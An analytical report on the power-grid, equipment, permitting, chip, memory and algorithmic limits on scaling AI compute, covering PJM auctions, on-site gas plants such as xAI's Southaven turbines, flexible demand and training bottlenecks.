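PJM secures most of its supply at auctions, where it pays plant owners to be available in a future year and some customers to be ready to cut their use. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) puts total supply at 145.8 GW for the year from June 2027, including capacity that some utilities arrange themselves.

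The forecast peak was 164.6 GW, but this can't be subtracted directly from accredited supply. In Langbein (2025), in *27/28 BRA Results*, PJM counts the region's capacity at an average of 77.2% of its maximum output. The peak has to be scaled in the same way, to 127.1 GW, and the 20% reserve then comes to about 25.3 GW. So:

145.8 − 127.1 − 25.3 = −6.6 GW

PJM later put the shortfall at 6.5 GW, after deducting about 0.1 GW for customers who cut their use when prices rise. PJM could still meet its forecast peak, but with a reserve margin of 14.8% instead of 20%. PJM (2025) attributes nearly 5.1 GW of that year's 5.25 GW rise in the forecast peak to data centres. Without this added data-centre demand, the shortfall would have been about 1.9 GW.

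PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) describes the next auction, in July 2026, which left a slightly larger gap.

| | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited capacity required | 152.4 GW | 156.0 GW |
| Accredited capacity secured | 145.8 GW | 149.2 GW |
| Shortfall | 6.6 GW | 6.8 GW |
| Reserve margin | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| New plants and additions to existing ones | 0.8 GW | 0.5 GW |
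| Price per megawatt per day | $333 | $325 |

Accredited supply rose by 3.4 GW, mostly because PJM raised the ratings and owners withheld less of their capacity. New plants and additions to existing ones contributed only 0.5 GW.

Both prices were at a regulatory cap, up from $29 for 2024/25. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* (Phillips) cites a PJM simulation in which the July price would have been $555 without the cap. This looks like the scarcity price one would expect from a bottleneck. A higher price would not have closed the gap in July, because owners had offered only 1.3 GW more than PJM bought. But it might bring in more plants for later years, and PJM warns that the cap can discourage investment.

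The shortfall also depends on demand that hasn't arrived yet. PJM planned a special purchase of 6.8 GW on 15-year contracts to fill the gap. In November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said it might need only 0.63 GW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large users (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the old forecasts counted projects that nobody was going to build, much of the shortage never existed. But the projects may instead have left because PJM couldn't supply them in time, which would mean that the shortage was real and the demand has moved elsewhere.

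Longer-term forecasts are even less certain. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) projected in May that the gap could reach 50–60 GW in the next decade. In August, PJM's consultant Charles River Associates expected a gap of about 30 GW in the early 2030s, according to S&P Global's *Gas turbine, copper supply seen as near-term data center constraints in PJM* (2026).

### Turbines, transformers and permits

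Even an approved plant may take years to build. PJM reports that lead times for gas turbines and the transformers that connect a plant to the grid have grown from about 18 months to three or four years. The whole schedule for a gas plant has grown from 24 months to 44. Charles River Associates found that recent gas projects took about 36 months from turbine order to operation, so a turbine ordered at the end of 2026 would start running around the end of 2029.

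Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, and more from 2028, based on construction records and satellite images. Plants due before then should already be under construction. CSIS notes that the country added gas capacity much faster from 2001 to 2005, when it built more than 220 GW, an average of 44 GW a year.

Manufacturers are expanding, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that more turbines have become available for resale, so lead times may shorten. But more turbines won't help a data centre that also lacks a transformer. Charles River Associates expects enough supplies for building data centres in the long term, but sees a risk of shortages between 2027 and 2030, especially of copper, the supply of which depends on how fast mines can expand.

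Permits also hold up many plants. About 57 GW of projects have completed PJM's studies and received or signed connection agreements, yet many remain unbuilt. Since 2020, developers have cancelled agreements for about 24 GW, including 13.5 GW of gas. Permitting accounted for 29% of changes to construction schedules between 2023 and 2025, and supply-chain delays for 23%, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

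PJM concludes that the bottleneck has moved from its queue to permits and equipment. PJM has an interest in saying this because critics have long blamed the queue, but the large stock of approved projects supports its claim about current delays. PJM also acknowledges that a plant due by June 2027 had probably applied between 2015 and 2021, so the old queue helped cause the current shortage.

### Political limits

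Power projects had moved through the Texas queue faster than through any other in the country. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect. ERCOT paused its first group study the same day and stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to start drawing power from the grid. In September, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres.

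The state resumed issuing permits in mid-November, but National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. A developer could therefore have permission to build but be unable to connect to the grid. ERCOT must report its findings by 10 December. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). She takes office in January (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

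*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that voters elsewhere rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. Such measures probably reach the ballot mostly where opposition is already strong, so the results overstate national opposition. In a national survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area.

Electricity bills are one reason the grid is slow to supply new data centres. Arshad cites a study by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University, who estimated that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas. Wholesale power makes up about 30–50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add about 6–10% to the bill if suppliers passed on all of it. Across four grids, the researchers linked $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs to the growth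 of data centres, which paid only 38% of that amount.

PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in July auction charges to data centres. Phillips advises treating this estimate with caution because it was preliminary and the monitor had argued for a separate data-centre auction. Disputes over who pays can delay new supply. In September the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power markets, only partly approved PJM's special purchase because it was concerned about how PJM would divide the cost. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, reports that PJM then postponed the purchase. PJM's amended plan would open the purchase in March 2027.

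FERC has also pressed grid operators to connect large users faster. In June it ordered them to justify their connection rules for these users, and most had filed proposals by late November. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* describes PJM's proposal to study data centres and new plants together in a single 12-month process, which should reduce conflicts between the two queues. But PJM doesn't expect to take the first applications until late November 2027, so the first studies would finish about the end of 2028. Developers would then still have to build the plants.

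### Too little generation or too few connections

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think generation itself is in short supply. They forecast that the United States will add barely 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade, while data centres alone grow by 21 GW in 2026. They estimate that the country's spare capacity is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind this forecast, and buyers of its research include investors in the power business. The forecast is nevertheless consistent with the results of PJM's two auctions and with a warning from NERC, which monitors grid reliability, that 13 of 23 areas in North America could run short of electricity over the next decade.

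Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity but can't get it to data centres. Grids have to meet peaks that last only a few hours a year, so much of their equipment sits idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. Power lines often limit supply even when plants have power to spare. Congestion and other grid inefficiencies cost the country $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before, partly because operators had to run expensive local plants when cheaper power couldn't reach customers.

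These accounts mostly describe different hours of the year. A plant that is idle in April has no spare power to offer on a January morning when every available plant is already running. A data centre that needs full power at all times is therefore limited by the shortage of accredited capacity. One that can reduce its demand for a few hours can use much of the idle capacity, if the lines can carry the power.

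Faster studies would help most if the waiting plants could run during shortages. PJM's 57 GW of approved projects would add about 43 GW of accredited capacity if they were all combined-cycle gas plants, but only 4 GW if they were all solar. The actual mix is in between, and many projects still need permits or equipment. Until those plants open, a developer that wants a lot of power at all hours may have to get it from outside the grid.

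## Generating power on site, and other ways round the grid

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants, most of which run on natural gas. Electricity generated on the customer's side of the meter is called behind-the-meter power, a term that also covers plants with no grid connection at all. Other developers try to manage with a weaker or smaller connection by using less power when the grid is strained or by spreading a training run over several sites.

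### Off-grid, temporary and mixed supply

An off-grid plant has to meet the data centre's full demand at all times, so it needs spare generators to cover repairs and breakdowns. Meta designed a campus in Ohio to run without ever connecting to the PJM grid, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. More often, a developer plans to run its own plant until the utility connects the site, then keep the generators as backup or move them elsewhere.

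In a mixed arrangement, the grid and an on-site plant both supply the data centre. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MW data centre with a 1,200 MW plant and permission to draw 250 MW from the grid. At full load, the plant has to supply at least 750 MW. If the whole plant fails, the data centre has to find that power elsewhere or shut down the equipment that needs it. Texas now lets sites cap their grid use in this way. The studies take as long as before, but the site can open with more load than the power lines alone could support.

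A data centre can also connect to an existing power plant. Texas regulators approved this for a 760 MW data centre and a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. This avoids building a new plant, but the grid loses some of its supply. For this project and a similar one, Texas therefore requires the data centre to cut its use or switch to backup, and the plant to return its full output to the grid, within 30 minutes of an instruction from the grid operator.

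### Choosing the equipment

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Speed | Efficiency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | about 400 MW | Four to six years from planning to operation in some regions, if combined-cycle | Highest of the gas-burning options when combined-cycle | Losing one unit removes a lot of power |
| Turbine derived from a jet engine | 30–115 MW | Reaches full output in 5–8 minutes, but delivery slots are scarce | Lower than combined-cycle | Smaller loss if one fails |
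| Piston engine | 0.5–20 MW | Manufacturers are expanding quickly | About 40% in one project | Many small units can cover for one another |
| Fuel cell | Banks of small units | Often easier to get a permit for | Uses gas without burning it | Unproven at gigawatt scale |
| Solar with batteries | Any size | Needs no air permit or gas pipeline | Uses no fuel | Needs very large batteries or grid backup |

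A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. It gets more electricity from the gas but is the slowest type of plant to build. Turbines of all kinds are also hard to get because utilities want them too. Holbrook and colleagues report that the first free factory slots are now after 2030. One buyer paid 16% above the contract price to take over someone else's earlier slot, or 46% more once all costs were included.

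Many developers have therefore turned to piston engines, which utilities seldom want. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to raise its total production capacity from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030. The engines use more fuel than a combined-cycle plant to generate the same amount of electricity. One campus has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to run about 750 MW of engines, which implies that they turn about 40% of its energy into electricity.

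Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction and produce much less air pollution than an engine. Solar panels need no fuel, but a 1 GW data centre would need 14 GWh of stored energy to get through a 14-hour winter night. That is over 200 times the battery capacity at a small solar-powered data centre in Sparks, Nevada. That site, which also has grid backup, was available 99.2% of the time over its first seven months. At that rate, it would be down for about 70 hours a year, compared with six for the average American grid connection.

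Many AI companies now accept more interruptions than other data-centre customers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's AI data centres aim for 99% availability, which allows up to 88 hours a year without service, and have no backup generators. This saves about $1 million per megawatt and makes on-site power more competitive, because spare equipment is one of the largest extra costs of generating power on site.

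### xAI's plants in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX, used temporary gas turbines to open its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis before the grid could fully supply it. The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* reports that the turbines started running in 2024 without an air permit, under an exemption lasting 364 days. xAI also paid $35 million for a substation to connect the site to the grid. It ran as many as 35 turbines, then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

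Running the chips on the turbines was harder than xAI had expected. During training, thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. Holbrook and colleagues report that power demand jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second. These swings wore down the turbine shafts, so xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb them.

xAI kept the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis but put its power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different regulator decides on permits. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental agency told xAI that turbines on flatbed trailers were "mobile" and could run for up to 12 months without an air permit. xAI installed its first turbines there between August and December and had at least 27 by April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, according to the complaint described in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI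 Colossus 2 turbines alive*. A plant connected to the grid typically takes about five years.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in April 2026. It estimated that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250 tons above which such a plant faces the main federal review for large polluters. By October xAI had 69 turbines in Southaven, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

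The Justice Department called the data centre a matter of national security and asked the court to dismiss the case. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but refused to dismiss it. On 30 October she also rejected the company's request for dismissal and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources. She has not yet decided whether to order them shut down while the case continues. Mississippi's regulator says the ruling doesn't bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. On 30 November the federal government asked the court for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

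Fines alone would probably not outweigh the value of opening early. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the fines could reach about $3.4 million a day. The turbines' 495 MW can supply roughly 410 MW of computing load, which would earn about $11 million a day if computing earns $10 billion per GW a year. An order to switch off the turbines would therefore cost the company far more than the fines.

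Mississippi approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines and 1.2 GW in March 2026. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* reports that the company plans to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. But the permanent turbines are late, and the state has let some of the temporary ones run for five months beyond the original 12 months. Even with a permit for a permanent plant, a developer can rely on temporary turbines for much longer than planned.

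### OpenAI's off-grid site

OpenAI chose a fully off-grid power plant for its campus in Shackelford County, Texas. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues expected the campus to start operating very soon. It is meant to have 1.4 GW of computing load and more than 500 Jenbacher piston engines of 4.25 MW each, with a combined capacity of at least 2.1 GW.

With cooling and other overhead, the campus would need about 1.7 GW at full load, so about 100 engines could be out of service without reducing computing. A plant with six 400 MW turbines would have more total capacity, but would fall short if two of them failed at once. The drawback of so many engines is maintenance. Engines of this type need major work after 60,000–80,000 hours, or roughly every eight to ten years. Once the fleet is that old, the operator will have to overhaul about one engine a week.

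### Why developers pay more to open sooner

Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an off-grid plant at about $5 billion per GW of computing load. They estimate that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion per GW a year, with a gross margin of at least 90%. The time needed to repay the plant is then:

$5 billion / ($100 billion × 0.9) × 365 ≈ 20 days

The revenue figure comes from SemiAnalysis's own model, and Anthropic's accounts suggest a much lower average. A 90% margin means revenue is ten times the direct costs, which are mostly computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion was 1.8 times its computing and infrastructure expenses of $8.9 billion. Some of that computing was for research. If 40% of the computing served customers, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, revenue was about 4.6 times the cost of serving them.

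These accounts also give a rough estimate of Anthropic's revenue per GW. The SemiAnalysis figures imply costs of up to $10 billion per GW a year. At that price, Anthropic's expenses would pay for about 1.8 GW, and its revenue would be $18 billion per GW a year, or $46 billion per GW used to serve customers. SemiAnalysis may be describing the newest chips at full prices, whereas Anthropic also uses older chips and sells subscriptions. Even so, SemiAnalysis's $100 billion looks more like a best case than an average. In June, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had themselves put Anthropic's sales to software developers at "tens of billions" of dollars per GW a year.

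| Annual revenue per GW of computing load | Time for revenue to equal the cost of the plant |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 18 days |
| $46 billion | 40 days |
| $18 billion | 100 days |
| $10 billion | 6 months |

Revenue of $10 billion would only cover $10 billion of computing costs, leaving nothing to pay for the plant. At that level, the payback calculation no longer shows that the investment is worthwhile.

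Delay can still cost more than the plant. A developer that has already bought its chips or signed a long lease has to pay even while the chips have no power. A year's wait would then lose nearly all of the $10 billion in revenue, or twice the cost of the plant. Spending an extra $5 billion on power would be worthwhile if it brought the opening forward by more than six months. A developer that can also postpone paying for its chips has much less to gain, because it avoids most of the cost of waiting.

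Fuel costs make little difference to this choice. At $3 per thousand cubic feet, one GW of piston engines running all year at the efficiency above would use about $220 million of gas. Engines 30% less efficient would add about $95 million to that bill, or 1% of $10 billion in annual revenue. A data centre with few paying customers has less reason to hurry, but the leading developers expect to use the capacity as soon as they can get it.

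### From orders to working plants

By September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 GW of firm orders for equipment to power AI data centres on site, including about 20 GW from the second quarter. They expected on-site plants to power about 3 GW of computing load in the United States by the end of the year, though elsewhere in the same article they describe the 3 GW as already running. A plant needs more capacity than its computing load because it also has to power cooling and have spare generators. At the ratio planned for Shackelford County, 75 GW of equipment would support about 49 GW of computing load, about 16 times the 3 GW.

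A firm order commits the buyer to pay, but some buyers have no site for the equipment, and others are reselling turbines from failed projects. The count comes from SemiAnalysis's paid database, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

Many projects stop early for lack of money. A developer could once secure a promising grid site for a few million dollars, but an off-grid plant for 1 GW of computing needs billions. Lenders want a customer with a long contract, customers want a believable completion date, and equipment makers won't give a date without a deposit. xAI avoided this problem by paying for its own plant. Companies such as VoltaGrid now build and run plants under long contracts, so the data-centre developer doesn't have to raise the money itself.

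Air permits can force a developer to change the whole design. Regulators calculate what a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. A plant that emits 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, which is fairly clean, reaches the 250-ton threshold at about 259 MW. In Dallas and Houston, where the air is already polluted, the threshold is 25 tons, so the same equipment would reach it at about 26 MW.

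Developers of Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus over which Oracle invoked force majeure, tried to stay below the 250-ton threshold. They divided the site into two plants and offered to cap emissions from one of them at 248.9 tons. The state said it could not enforce a limit so close to the threshold, so the developers lowered both caps to 245 tons. After more than 7,000 public comments, they withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells. The new design would emit about 37 tons, but the state's Supreme Court paused its permit in August.

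The campus also lacks gas, and the owner has moved its pipeline's due date from August 2026 to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues think gas will arrive in April or May, but that there won't be enough for the full 2.45 GW until mid-2028. Developers can build pipelines within Texas more easily, which helps explain why so many on-site plants are there. But according to TechRadar's *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center* (2026), the incoming governor's promised pause on approvals could complicate new projects there, such as the 748 MW plant SpaceX has applied for.

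Construction workers are scarce as well. Holbrook and colleagues project that data-centre construction will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, and the United States has only about 10,200 of them. Piston engines don't need boilermakers, but installing them takes electricians, whom the data centre also needs. Fuel cells require less specialised labour on site.

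An off-grid plant also has to do jobs that the grid normally does for a data centre. The heavy spinning generators on a large grid cushion sudden changes in demand and, during a short circuit, deliver a surge of current that trips the safety breakers. Engines and turbines can supply 5–10 times their normal current in a short circuit, but fuel cells and batteries can supply only about 1.2–2 times, which may be too little to trip ordinary breakers. Fuel cells also need supercapacitors to cope with sudden jumps in demand. Project Jupiter might need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest earlier installation had 58 MW.

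### Shared shortages

Many of the equipment shortages that delay grid projects also delay plants built to avoid the grid. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (June 2026) covers 220 kinds of equipment used by grid-connected and on-site power systems. In a summary of the research, RAND concludes that going off-grid can avoid some permit and connection problems but not the equipment shortages. Generating equipment, including gas turbines, was generally more vulnerable than transmission equipment because fewer companies make it and imports fluctuate more.

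RAND estimated that supply disruptions could reduce the available capacity of grid-connected generation by about 7–31% by 2030, compared with a future without further delays. Disruptions to battery supplies could reduce the effective capacity of on-site systems by about 8%. These figures come from illustrative scenarios, not forecasts. The on-site scenario covers only batteries and not gas turbines, so the figures are not a like-for-like comparison of on-site and grid power.

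Buying an earlier delivery slot for a turbine only makes another company wait longer. Piston engines and fuel cells help the industry more, because their makers are adding factory capacity that utilities would mostly not have used. However, a site with plenty of engines may still have to wait for transformers and switchgear.

### Using less power at peak times

Data centres could use some of the grid's idle capacity if they cut back at peak times. A grid that can serve a peak of 100 GW could in principle add 5 GW of data centres, provided they cut back whenever other customers use more than 95 GW.

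In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University (2025) applied this reasoning to 22 American grid areas that together serve 95% of the country's peak demand. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and assumed that each grid could serve no more than its highest summer and winter demand in those years. They then calculated how much constant load each area could add if the new users gave up a small share of their yearly electricity.

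| Share of yearly electricity given up | New load the grid could carry | Hours a year with some reduction | Average length of a reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours, or cutting the load by an average of about a quarter over 85 hours. A data centre could pause some training, send customers' requests to another region, or run on batteries or generators for a while. At $10 billion of revenue per GW a year, losing 0.25% would cost about $25 million per GW, far less than a year's delay would.

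Flexible demand could also have closed the 6.6 GW gap in PJM's auction for 2027/28. Based on PJM's planning figures, about 7 GW of data centres that could switch off at peak demand would have been enough.

The main objection to the Duke calculation is that it leaves out power lines, which may already be full where a data centre would connect. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat their result as the amount of load that could connect without upgrades. But they also left out the reserve that grids keep above their highest past demand, which may have made the estimate too low. Since 2024, new data centres and other users have taken up some of the spare capacity.

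Flexibility also needs contracts and rules that make data centres cut their use when asked. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could free up tens of gigawatts, but expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow its adoption. Texas has started to offer large users a full-capacity connection if they let the grid operator reduce their demand when the lines are strained. According to Latitude Media's *The US grid may have over 100 GW of load to spare*, it is hard to establish how many data centres already work flexibly.

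Over a longer period, flexibility can replace some new power plants. A second Duke study modelled the next decade and estimated that flexibility would save the electricity system $40–150 billion in most scenarios, according to the Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026). Modelled investment in new combined-cycle gas plants fell by 10–50%, and fell least when data centres avoided only the top 1% of peak hours.

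### Spreading training over several sites

A developer can also divide a training run among several data centres, so that no single grid has to supply all of it. Based on the Duke figures, only five of the 22 grid areas could add the 6 GW that Epoch AI projected for a training run in 2030, even if the site gave up 0.25% of its electricity. Sixteen could add 1 GW. So six sites of 1 GW would be much easier to place than one site of 6 GW, although power lines might still limit where they could go.

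In the simplest version of training across several sites, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on different examples. The sites then combine their adjustments so that the copies stay the same. For a model with a trillion parameters, a set of adjustments at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. A link carrying 10 terabits a second would need at least 1.6 seconds to send it. If the sites do this after every 20 seconds of training and the chips have to wait, the chips are idle about 7% of the time. A link with a tenth of the capacity would leave them idle almost half the time.

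The main objection is therefore the cost and difficulty of moving so much data between sites. Developers can send less by compressing the adjustments or combining them less often, but either change may make the model learn less from the same computation. EPRI reports that existing multi-site training uses sites 15–50 miles apart, which may leave them all on the same strained grid. Sites in different regions avoid that problem but need much longer high-capacity links. RL is easier to spread out because distant sites can generate rollouts and send back only the text and scores. They still need regular copies of the updated model.

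Spreading a training run across several sites helps when power is available in several places but no single place has enough. It doesn't reduce the total electricity the run needs, so if generation is short across the whole country, the developer still has to build plants or outbid other users.

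## The limits set by chips, memory and algorithms

A data centre with plenty of power still needs chips, and only a few companies can make them. Better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips by achieving the same performance with less computation, but researchers need chips to test those algorithms.

### From wafer to finished chip

AI chips such as Nvidia's combine parts from separate production lines. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the processors on silicon wafers. Memory makers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor much faster than ordinary memory. Advanced packaging then joins processors and HBM on a shared base with very dense wiring. Each finished chip needs a set amount of processors, HBM and packaging, so extra processors are useless without matching memory.

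The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes most of the processors for frontier AI. In October 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand in AI was still large, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026). Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October earnings call lists four new factories for 3-nanometre chips, a recent generation. Two should start production in 2027 and two in 2028. TSMC normally stops expanding a generation once it has reached its planned capacity, so these factories are a sign of unusual demand. It is also converting older equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and expects to more than double its capacity for the newer 2-nanometre generation in 2027. But chipmaking equipment is in short supply, so spending more would probably not bring the dates forward by much.

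In August 2024, Epoch AI named packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main constraints on AI chip production. Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA still listed both as constraints in November 2026 and expects the shortages to persist "in the coming years". TSMC has promised enough capacity for its CoWoS packaging, which is widely used in AI chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). If TSMC keeps that promise, memory will be scarcer than packaging.

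Memory prices also show the clearest signs of scarcity. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, had revenue of 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, a margin of 80%. TSMC's margin was 59%, but TSMC has few rivals in its newest processes and could charge high prices without a shortage. SK Hynix has about 57% of the HBM market but only 32% of the wider market for working memory, where competition from Samsung and Micron would normally hold prices down. The research firm Gartner expected prices of memory and solid-state drives to rise by a combined 130% by the end of 2026.

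SK Hynix says the memory shortage could last through 2030. The company benefits if customers believe this, because they then have more reason to sign long contracts. Such contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, so many buyers seem to expect memory to stay scarce through at least 2028. Investors are less confident, and the company's shares have lost about half their value since their mid-year peak amid fears that AI spending will slow, partly because of delays in building data centres.

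Memory supply takes years to expand. *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that in March the chairman of SK Hynix's parent company estimated the supply of memory wafers to be more than 20% below demand. He said adding wafers takes at least four to five years. SK Hynix plans to finish an HBM packaging and testing plant at the end of 2027, and Samsung and Micron expect new factories to start in 2028.

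The memory shortage also affects personal computers and smartphones, because memory makers have moved production from ordinary memory to HBM. Gartner expected shipments of personal computers to fall by 10.4% in 2026 and those of smartphones by 8.4%. AI computing capacity has still grown fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it grows about 3.3-fold a year worldwide. The shortages have therefore not stopped this growth, though they may have slowed it.

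In 2024 Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the chip supply would let one developer train a model on the equivalent of 100 million H100s (range: 20 million to 400 million), enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The estimate assumed that manufacturers would carry out their planned expansions of packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Moving data between chips

Even a developer with plenty of chips can't keep shortening a training run by adding more. Chips have to read numbers from memory and exchange results with one another, and both take time.

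Multiplying two square tables of numbers with d rows each takes about 2d³ operations, but the chip reads or writes only about 3d² numbers. If d is 3,000, the chip does 2,000 operations for each number it moves, so it can read the next numbers while it is calculating. If d is 30, it does only 20 and spends much of its time waiting for memory. Large calculations therefore use more of a chip's computing capacity than small ones.

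Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains how larger training runs break the work into smaller pieces. Developers can give each chip different examples, different layers of the model, different parts of each calculation or, in sparse models, different experts. The training run for the language model Falcon-180B split the examples 64 ways and the layers and calculations eight ways each, so it used 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. Chips that divide the examples have to exchange results only once per update, while chips that share a calculation have to exchange them after every one or two multiplications.

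To use 100 times as much computation in the same three months, a developer needs 100 times as many chips. By the Chinchilla rule, the model has ten times the parameters and trains on ten times the text. If each update uses the same amount of text as before, there are ten times as many updates, each with ten times the arithmetic. That arithmetic is split among 100 times as many chips, so each chip does a tenth as much per update and spends a larger share of its time moving data.

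Epoch AI estimates that, with the hardware and methods of 2024, chips would start to spend too much time waiting for data in three-month runs of more than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A developer could still train a larger model, but would need more chips and electricity for each useful operation. Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach this size in about three years, but its own figures imply nearly four, until about 2028, because the gap was 400-fold and computation was growing four- to fivefold a year. Newer chips don't necessarily raise the limit. The H100 calculates faster than its predecessor, the A100, but its memory and connections did not speed up as much, so its limit is lower.

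Beyond this there is a hard limit from latency, the minimum delay when one chip sends a result to another. Each update has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards to make predictions and backwards to work out the adjustments. In Epoch AI's example, a model has 120 layers with two multiplications each, so an update needs 4 × 120 = 480 exchanges. At 9 microseconds each, an update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, however many chips the developer has. About 1.8 billion updates fit into three months. If each uses 4 million tokens, as in the training of GPT-3, the model can train on about 7,300 trillion tokens, enough for about 365 trillion parameters. In general:

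largest model = (training time × tokens per update) / (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI rounds the result to 400 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

Developers could raise both limits by using more text per update, because they would then need fewer updates. Beyond a certain amount, called the critical batch size, extra text in an update teaches the model little more. But this size grows as models improve. One 2024 study found that it rises roughly with the square root of the total text. For a model with 15 trillion parameters, that formula gives about 110 million tokens per update, nearly 30 times as many as for GPT-3. Chips would then remain efficient up to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This estimate extrapolates from much smaller models, but it suggests that better methods could overcome the limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Using fewer layers would also help, though researchers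 have published little on how much this would reduce performance. Faster connections would help too, but latency has improved more slowly than any other important measure of chip performance since 2017.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the computation needed for a given performance falls. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer can match this year's model next year with a third of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, better methods had cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year.

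For newer models, researchers usually have to infer the rate of progress in methods. They estimate how much of the improvement came from extra computation and attribute the rest to better methods. If a model used twice as much computation as they think, they will overstate the progress in methods by a factor of two. This is a serious problem for models released since 2024, because their developers disclose so little.

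Most of the estimates in the table come from papers that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Two others are from December 2025, one by Epoch AI and one by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

| Estimate | Factor by which the computation needed falls each year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 1.5 for small models, 2.5 for frontier models | Pretraining |
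| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | Pretraining |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 | All stages of training |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6, with a range of 1–50 | Overall capability on benchmarks |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 | All stages of training |
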